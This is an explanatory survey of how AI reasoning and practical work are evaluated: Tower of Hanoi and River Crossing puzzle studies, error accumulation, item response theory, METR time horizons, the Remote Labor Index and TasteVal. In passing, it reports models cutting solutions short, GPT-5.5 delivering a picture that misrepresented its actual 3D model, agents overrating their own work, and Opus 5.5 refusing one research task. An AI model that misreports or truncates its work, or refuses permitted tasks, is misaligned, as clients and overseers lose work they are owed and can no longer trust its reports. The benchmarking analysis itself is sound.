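- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n discs stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
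- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one gap between them. They have to swap sides by sliding forwards or jumping over one piece of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to match a given pattern.

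The models had to write out the full list of moves, and a single illegal move gave an attempt a score of zero. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, a version of the same model without the reasoning training.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without thinking on puzzles of increasing size. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking helped. On large ones, every model scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

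Two other results seemed to support the idea of a collapse. The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but it began to shorten near the size at which they failed, although most were well below their output limit. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

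### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out an answer.

A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write. The solution for 12 discs has 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit that Apple set for most of the models. The solution for 13 discs takes about 82,000 tokens and doesn't fit. A model with that limit would have failed at 13 discs however good it was at the puzzle.

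But the failures began at seven or eight discs, where the solution takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen conceded this in a revised version and suggested the models were choosing to cut long lists short. In a rerun by someone else, one model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Stopping to save space explains some failures but probably not most of them. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake in the eight-disc puzzle typically came about 40 moves into a 255-move solution. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list rather than a wrong move near the start. The revised version also removes the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

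The objection to River Crossing was stronger. Apple had used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, and mathematicians have shown that this version has no solution. A model that correctly recognised these puzzles as impossible got the same zero as one that gave up. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say their main finding stands because most models failed with as few as three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

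Lawsen also noted that the Blocks World instructions asked for the shortest solution, although the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have been working on a harder problem than the one Apple graded.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. This shows that the models had the method available, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and they had probably seen many such programs in training.

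Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using a program to a student using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. This is a fair reason to forbid tools if the aim is to see what a model can do without them. But a student who makes an error while copying out a thousand lines of working may still understand integration.

### Reruns on solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, and five pairs was the hardest case.

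A puzzle with more steps can be much easier than one with fewer. With four seats in the boat, the solver can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. No actor is ever separated from their agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but once a model has found the routine, it only has to keep count. With three seats and five pairs, the solver has to split pairs up, and nearly every way of doing so eventually breaks the rule.

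Gemini also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the kind with which the models Apple tested had failed to get three pairs across. A few slips in a long task are unlikely to explain that earlier failure, because a model that got each crossing right 99% of the time would complete 11 of them 90% of the time. The models that nearly always failed must have made far more mistakes than that, so River Crossing is better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi that they reasoned badly. However, it doesn't show a limit on all models of the kind.

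Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the output limit on the Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs, and in most trials they made legal moves but moved in loops.

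The researchers conclude that the puzzle is difficult because of its structure, not the length of the output. Their experiment split the 255 moves into short stages, and the result is evidence against the output limit as an explanation. But there were still 255 chances to make a mistake, and a mistake in any stage ruined the whole attempt.

### How small slips add up

With ten discs, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves. A model that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the puzzle only about 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of discs.

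| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

In the 99.9% column, success falls from 97% with 5 discs to 2% with 12, although the model is just as accurate on each move. On a chart of success against number of discs, this would look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

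If the models already had the method and slipped while carrying it out, that would also explain why giving it to them did not help.

The same arithmetic shows how far a model can get. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 69 steps for 99% accuracy, 693 for 99.9% and 6,931 for 99.99%. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps but makes the achievable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while models are becoming able to do much longer tasks.

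The paper tests execution on its own with a simple adding game. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. On each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. The model needs no outside facts and no plan. Qwen3-32B, answering without written working, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes was below half.

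Models that think before answering did far better. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432. A test of short sums might have shown almost no difference between the two models.

### Do the mistakes come at random?

The table uses the same error rate for every move, but in Apple's results the rate seems to have been higher on larger puzzles. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually made its first mistake after about 100 moves, which suggests an error rate of around 1%. At that rate it should have solved the five-disc puzzle about 73% of the time, but it was almost perfect. With 12 discs, it went wrong before move 50.

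One possible reason is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. In the adding game, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but thinking models did not, so this effect is unlikely to explain Apple's results with thinking models.

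Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer another explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. (Raju is the physicist who collected the unpublished problems described earlier.) Before producing each token, a language model weights the parts of the preceding text by how much they matter. In their theory, these weights are slightly wrong, the errors build up over a long text full of similar tokens, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

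Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If that second number is two, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The formula therefore predicts near-perfect results on short tasks followed by a steeper fall, which is closer to what Apple saw.

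To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave three models from 2025 an exact rule for choosing each move and shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, and it followed the formula well. They conclude that the decline came from accumulated errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so the good fit is only moderate support. A separate experiment on multiplication is more persuasive. When told to write each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels make it easier to keep the digits apart without making multiplication easier to understand.

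The theory also failed once, on ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. When the prompt made the model follow one particular procedure, its results fitted the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been choosing different methods for different lengths, which would be an error in choosing a method rather than a slip in carrying one out.

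*LEAD*, a paper from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found that some mistakes are not random. The researchers gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, starting fresh each time. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were fairly rare and evenly spread. On Checker Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got nearly all the moves right, but on the longer puzzles they failed a few hard moves more than half the time. The hard moves differed between models.

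Voting helps to tell the two patterns apart. Checker Jumping with 13 pieces a side takes 195 moves. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will finish the puzzle 14% of the time. If it makes each move by a majority vote of three attempts, it will finish about 94% of the time, because random errors seldom occur in two of the three attempts. Suppose instead that the model always gets 194 of the moves right but gets the other one right only 40% of the time. It will finish 40% of the time without voting and 35% with it. More votes would lower the rate further, because the model usually picks the wrong move.

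When the model's attempts disagreed, the researchers had it plan eight moves ahead, which got it past many of the hard moves. With this planning, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side, compared with 11 without it. So some failures came from misjudging a particular position, even with the right strategy in the prompt, and looking further ahead corrected them.

### Results with newer models

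Newer models get further, but they still fail when a puzzle gets large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with at least five levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro did best on a logic puzzle that requires making a set of conditions true at once, and passed all six levels. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at level 6.

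Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually and one that relies on shortcuts should fail abruptly, but a tiny, constant error rate per move can also cause abrupt failure when the number of moves grows quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

The marking also has problems. The token limit was high enough for the easier levels, but the researchers did not raise it for the harder ones. Their "collapse" category includes answers cut off by the limit, so it may again mix poor reasoning with too few tokens. The program that checks Checker Jumping is also too lenient, because it accepts a jump over a piece of either colour.

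*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on artificial reasoning tasks unlike those in their training data. As with Apple's puzzles, the researchers could choose how many levels deep each task went. Without tools, Sol solved all ten tasks at depth 15 and Opus solved six. At depth 127, each solved three out of 100. At depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus none.

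With tools, both models solved all ten shallow tasks. In one comparison on deep tasks, accuracy was at least 88% with tools and 1% without. A model has to understand a task to give a computer the right calculation, so most of the failures without tools probably came from errors in carrying out a long calculation rather than from misunderstanding the task. The 1% score is therefore a poor guide for someone who will use the model with tools.

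### Two ways to score 30%

Apple's tests at least reported accuracy for each size of puzzle. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks and publish one average.

Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any task, easy or hard. A second model always solves the easiest 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 30%, so the score doesn't distinguish an unreliable model from one that can't do the harder tasks.

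Which model is better depends on how many of the tasks are easy. If 80% of a company's tasks are as easy as the ones the second model can do, that model will complete 80% of them and the first will still complete 30%. If only 10% are that easy, the first model will complete three times as many as the second.

The average can also change without any change in the models. If the benchmark's designers added enough easy tasks to raise their share from 30% to 60%, the second model's score would rise to 60% and the first model's would stay at 30%.

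### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, tries to separate the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of the questions. The simplest version gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% and 12% if it is one or two units lower. Researchers collect the results of many models on many items, then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit them.

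This is better than ranking questions by how many models fail them, because it accounts for which models fail. A question that only weak models get wrong is easier than one that the same number of strong models get wrong.

The formula also shows why two models of different ability can get almost the same score. Take one model with ability 1 and another with ability 2. On an item with difficulty −3, they succeed 98% and 99% of the time. On an item with difficulty 1.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. On an item with difficulty 6, neither has more than a 2% chance. A test of mostly very easy or very hard items will therefore give them nearly the same score.

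The simple version assumes that every model's success falls off with difficulty in the same way, so it can't describe the model that solves 30% of items at every difficulty. It also assumes that all models find the same items hard, which is only roughly true. In the study by Utsho and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on different puzzles, and a single ability score can't show that. An item may also look very difficult only because its answer key is wrong, as on FrontierMath.

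### The mix in 25 benchmarks

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used this method to estimate the difficulty of every item in 25 well-known benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different strengths up to 32 times on each item. They then put each benchmark's items on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for two problems.

The first problem is a mix of easy and hard items that doesn't match what the reader cares about. The measure of this mismatch is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match a chosen mix, or an even spread if nobody has specified one. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were off by at least 0.10, a tenth of the whole scale. MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, was off by 0.164, and GPQA Diamond by 0.080.

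They also proved a limit on how much a mismatch can distort one model's lead over another. If the lead changes by at most one percentage point for each hundredth of the difficulty scale, a mismatch of 0.164 can distort it by at most 16.4 points. A model with a true lead of 20 points would still appear ahead, but a lead of five points could disappear or reverse.

An even spread of difficulty is a convenient default rather than a natural one. Sun and colleagues show that it is the most cautious choice when one doesn't know where on the scale two models differ, but they don't claim that it is always best. The result also depends on how one draws the scale, because stretching the hard end would make an evenly spread test look short of hard tasks. A hospital or a software company would do better to estimate the mix of easy and hard tasks in its own work.

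The second problem is a gap, a stretch of the scale with no items. If a model improves only on tasks in that range, its score may not change, no matter how many times the researchers repeat the test. Eight of the benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, an American mathematics contest with only 30 problems a year, the five largest gaps added up to about half the scale.

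A benchmark can have an even spread of tasks overall and still have a large gap. CORE-Bench Hard had the most even spread of all 25 benchmarks, with a mismatch of only 0.036, but its largest gap was 0.113. Small tests are bound to have gaps, and CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks. However, HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, had a larger gap of 0.165.

Sun and colleagues filled some gaps in difficulty by having a language model rewrite existing questions until they reached the required level. People checked the final questions. Adding three questions to each benchmark shortened its three largest gaps by a combined 21% to 39%.

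### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

A gap of this kind affected one of the most widely reported AI results of 2025. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result gave little evidence about whether the models had gained new abilities.

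The argument is based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the five problems that the models solved had ratings of 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth had a rating of 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Only two other Olympiad problems since 2000 had ratings that high.

A model that could solve every problem rated up to 25 and one that could solve every problem rated up to 45 would both have scored five out of six. Older systems had already solved problems in that range. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from an American contest a few months earlier, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The score therefore did not show an advance on those systems, and it ruled out only an extremely large advance.

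The sixth problem would have been much more informative if it had been rated 35 or 40. Solving it would have matched or come close to AlphaProof's best result, and failing would have been some evidence of a limit. Epoch AI still credits the models with reliability, because they had only one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

Chen's ratings describe difficulty for people, as FrontierMath's tiers do. The first problem, rated 5, is about covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence. The models needed paragraphs of algebra, and no publicly available model solved the problem in a separate test. Some of the seemingly easy problems may therefore have been harder for the models than their ratings suggest.

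### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, accounts for task difficulty when it summarises results. It measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The calculation resembles item response theory, with the time a person needs in place of an estimated difficulty. If t is that time and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

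P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and k is 1. It will complete 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The model can't necessarily work alone for four hours, because the figure refers to how long a person would take.

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an average, since adding easy tasks to the test does not automatically raise it. Researchers can also use it to track progress over several years. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* cites METR's 2025 estimate that the horizon of the leading models was doubling about every seven months, which would multiply it by about 3.3 each year.

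That 3.3-fold growth in horizon could come from better judgement, fewer slips or a scaffold that catches mistakes, and the number alone doesn't show which. In the simple formula for slips, halving the error rate per step, for example by going from 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy, doubles the length of task a model can complete, so the growth doesn't mean that the models' reasoning became 3.3 times as good.

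Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. Getting 100 pairs across a river takes far more crossings than getting five across, but it was easier for Gemini. In office work, a person might need a day to rename thousands of files and an hour to decide which of two suppliers to trust. A model could do the first easily and get the second wrong. Estimates of human time also depend on who does the task, since somebody who wrote a program may fix it in ten minutes when a newcomer needs two hours.

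A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. In the example above, the model would reach 80% only on tasks of an hour or less, and 95% only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less. A company that cannot check the results would care more about the 13-minute figure than the four-hour one.

The estimates also become less certain as models improve. Tasks that take a person several days are expensive to create and time, so tests usually include few of them. Once a model can do nearly all the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long ones, and a faulty grader on one of these could noticeably lower it.

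## Remote Labor Index and TasteVal: judgement in practical work

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as planning an apartment or animating an advertisement. When it came out in October 2025, the best AI agent matched a professional on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

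A freelance project takes knowledge, judgement, skill with software and hours of careful work, so the low first score could have had many causes. TasteVal, a benchmark from October 2026, tests one kind of judgement separately by having the model choose experiments in AI research and a coding agent carry them out.

### Real projects, compared with a professional's work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects finished jobs, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The agent gets only the brief and the files. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took 450 hours.

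One brief calls for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment. The agent receives a scanned floor plan, photographs and some measurements. It must produce drawings to scale, realistic images of each bathroom and an editable 3D model.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, as well as most kinds of writing, partly because models could already do many of those writing jobs. The 2.5% therefore doesn't estimate how much remote work AI could do. This selection was milder than the filter on Humanity's Last Exam because it removed whole categories of work rather than the individual projects that models got right.

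Three human evaluators review each project's brief and files, the agent's work and a professional's version. The agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and there is no partial credit. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards.

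### Did the evaluators reject good work?

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When nearly all the work fails, high agreement is weak evidence that the evaluators can recognise the few successes.

Better evidence comes from a recheck in which two of the researchers graded a random sample of 50 projects themselves. They found no case in which the evaluators had wrongly rejected an agent's work, which puts the rate of wrong rejections below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Even if 5.8% of the rejections were wrong, the best score at launch would rise only from 2.5% to about 8%. In the physics audit, by contrast, rejected answers were seldom due to the model's mistakes.

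Impossible projects are also unlikely to explain the low score, since a professional had completed each one. However, the professionals may have been able to ask the clients questions, which the agents were told not to do.

### What went wrong in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators described in about 400 evaluations. A single piece of work could have several of them.

| Fault | Share of agents' work | Example |
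|---|---|---|
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | A file that is empty or will not open |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childish drawings made of simple shapes |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

Corrupted files and incomplete work together affected at most 53% of the deliverables, and less if some had both faults. At least 47% were therefore complete and readable, but evaluators rejected nearly all of those as below a professional standard.

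It is harder to say how much of this was poor judgement, because the categories describe the work and not the cause. Some of the agents used Veo 3, a Google video generator that makes clips of about eight seconds, so an eight-minute video would require making 60 clips and joining them. The agent that delivered an eight-second video may have misread the brief, failed to join the clips, or decided that one was enough. But it also either didn't notice that the video was a sixtieth of the requested length or didn't act on it.

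A childish drawing is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have known what a good drawing looks like but been unable to make one with the software, or it may not have seen that the drawing was bad. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

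The choice of tools made some difference, but its effect is hard to measure because so few projects succeeded. GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it controlled a desktop computer, a difference of about two projects. The desktop sessions had a default limit of one hour, and the average deliverable cost only $2.34 to generate, so an agent with more time and a larger budget might have done better.

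### What newer results add

The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models had up to 24 hours per project, a graphics chip when they needed one, and more than 30 professional programs for design, sound and video. Some of the improvement probably came from this scaffold, as on CORE-Bench, but how much is unknown because the Center did not run the old models with the new tools.

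Agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so the Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that reviewed it as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center says that this improved results, but it gives no score without the reviewer. If an agent can fix a fault once the reviewer points it out, it had the skill to do better but did not judge its own work critically enough.

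Slips in long tasks seem to be a smaller part of the problem than one might expect. If they were the main cause, agents should succeed less often on projects that take a professional longer, but their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly. METR's time horizon therefore does not fit this benchmark. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, yet they could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. Slips may still cause failures within particular projects, because a professional's working time is only a rough guide to how many steps a model needs.

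The update gives examples of faults but does not repeat the 2025 count. Fable 5 produced a convincing picture of an engagement ring, but a closer look at the 3D model showed crudely rounded prongs around the stone. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture it delivered of the redesigned bathroom. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the picture did not show the design the client would receive.

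An AI grader missed too many faults of this kind. The Center had adjusted it to match human evaluators' results for earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It also gave Opus 4.8 a score more than twice as high as people did. The grader ranked the models in nearly the right order, but the lower human scores are more accurate, and anyone who relied on the grader's scores would have greatly overestimated how much of the work a client could use.

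By November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses of Fable 5.2 were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. That is one user's impression, but a test at Epoch AI also suggests that models now produce partly good work even when they fail. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models averaged 65% on a detailed marking scheme. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

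A piece of work can score 65% and still fail to meet that standard. A chart with the right data, a clear title and a misleading scale might earn two-thirds of the marks, but an editor would still send it back, and it would score zero on the Remote Labor Index.

### How TasteVal separates judgement from execution

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides a research project between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then interprets the results and decides what to try next.

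The Researcher cannot run experiments itself or see the Coder's program. A monitor sends back any description that contains code or leaves important research decisions to the Coder. Another monitor checks that the Coder's reports contain no advice. A model's programming skill therefore has little effect on how well it does.

Jaffe and Sherburn published one sample task, which is not in the benchmark. The Researcher must choose about a tenth of a large collection of web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on that selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts new text in all nine languages. The collection has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher must decide how much of each language to include, which pages are junk, and whether to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

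The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret to prevent contamination. The tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist harmful prompts. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single graphics chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same Coder under the same limits. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became that task's baseline.

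### What a score of 2.3 means

TasteVal measures how much computing time the Researcher needs to reach a given result:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If an expert reaches their final score after the full 40 hours and a model first reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead takes the full 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert reached that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

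Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across tasks using the geometric mean, which suits ratios. A model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and equally efficient on another gets √(4 × 1), or 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best expert attempts on this kind of task, but weak evidence of how much more efficient. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring the other models and the experts on only the remaining seven left its multiplier almost unchanged, at 2.25.

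The figure is also partly indirect. TasteVal compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5, then uses models near the level of both Opus 5 and the experts to convert the result into a comparison with the experts. Opus 5.5's more efficient search also did not lead to a much better final product. Its improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14% larger than the experts'.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets their average over six runs against the best human attempt. It also leaves out cost. A run by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, and a run by an expert cost $9,123 including pay.

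### How well does the separation work?

The division of labour might handicap the models, since a researcher who writes the code may notice things that a report leaves out. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. This shows no sign of a handicap, but the result is too uncertain to rule out a moderate one.

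The separation works less well for very weak models. GPT-3.5 proposed an average of 403 experiments per run, and the monitor rejected 233 of them, so its multiplier of 0.01 partly reflects trouble writing a usable description. A newer model like o1 rarely had this problem, and older models of its kind typically made small adjustments to their first working solution instead of trying different ones, so o1's score of 0.07 is much better evidence of poor judgement.

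TasteVal does not separate judgement from recall. A Researcher that knows many published methods has more good experiments to choose from. Jaffe and Sherburn found that most of the stronger solutions combined or adapted existing methods. In 540 solutions by 18 models, they found no major component that was new to the research literature. The experts' solutions also mostly combined known methods. All the Researchers could search the web, which reduces but does not remove the advantage of a good memory.

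A model's score also depends on how much it reasons. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.58 at its low reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model had worse judgement than the experts, when it had just reasoned less about the problem.

The records of the runs show weaknesses that the overall score does not reflect. The best human researchers began by repeating an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Its multiplier was 1.72, so a model can do well overall and still be worse than a good scientist at judging whether a result is meaningful.

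### A realistic test and a narrow one

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than TasteVal, so a company that wants to know whether an agent can produce an advertisement will learn more from it. But if the agent fails, the score does not show whether the company should use a different model or give the agent better software, a clearer brief or a reviewer.

TasteVal narrows down the cause, but its conditions suit models. Every task provides a quick, reliable score, so a Researcher can always check its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and its exact definition on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Part of this drop is expected, because the experts in the comparison still had the score. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance. But it suggests that choosing experiments is harder when you also have to work out what counts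 as success, as designers and researchers often do.

TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, but choosing the problem may be the harder part of research, as Sous argues about physics. *rTaste* (2026) describes a test that starts from a published paper and lets agents decide what to investigate.

Researchers could apply TasteVal's division of labour to freelance work. A model would tell a skilled designer what to draw, and the designer would follow the instructions without improving them. If evaluators accepted many more of the results, the model's earlier failures would have come mostly from its use of the software. If the drawings were well made but still wrong for the client, the cause would be the model's poor judgement. It would be hard to stop the designer from quietly fixing bad ideas, which is why TasteVal has a monitor for the Coder's advice.

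### Whose taste counts?

Human graders may reward what they personally like. To limit this, the Remote Labor Index instructs evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would and to forgive faults that the professional's work also has. But evaluators still have to decide what a reasonable client would accept.

Preferences show up more clearly when evaluators compare two agents' work and say which is better, or that neither is. Evaluators gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They chose opposite sides in 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one evaluator preferred an agent's work and the other said neither was better.

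At launch, evaluators' taste could hardly have affected the main result, because rejecting work such as an empty file doesn't require good taste. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as agents' work improves, since more of it will be borderline. Evaluators' preferences can therefore affect a score of 41.3% more than they could affect the earlier 2.5%.

The evaluators also knew which version came from a professional, and their training included a list of common faults in AI work. An evaluator who dislikes AI-generated art might judge it more strictly, and a majority vote does not remove a prejudice that most evaluators share. One check would be to include a second professional's work among the AI submissions, without telling the evaluators, and see how often they accepted it. If they accepted only 80% of it, an agent's 41.3% would look better.

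Some preference belongs in a test of design work, because pleasing the client is part of the job. Preference is a bigger problem in a test of research judgement, where the most popular proposal may not be the one that works. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and scored them by agreement with experienced researchers. Estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%, even after they had discussed their differences and the team had kept only confident judgements. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on the 92 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

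When Fable 5 disagreed with the researchers, it may have judged poorly or picked the better proposal. The comparison cannot show which, because it does not depend on how the research turns out. In TasteVal, the Coder runs the chosen experiments and a program scores the solution on data the Researcher has not seen, so an unpopular idea gets full credit if it works.

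## Checks that separate recall, judgement and faulty grading

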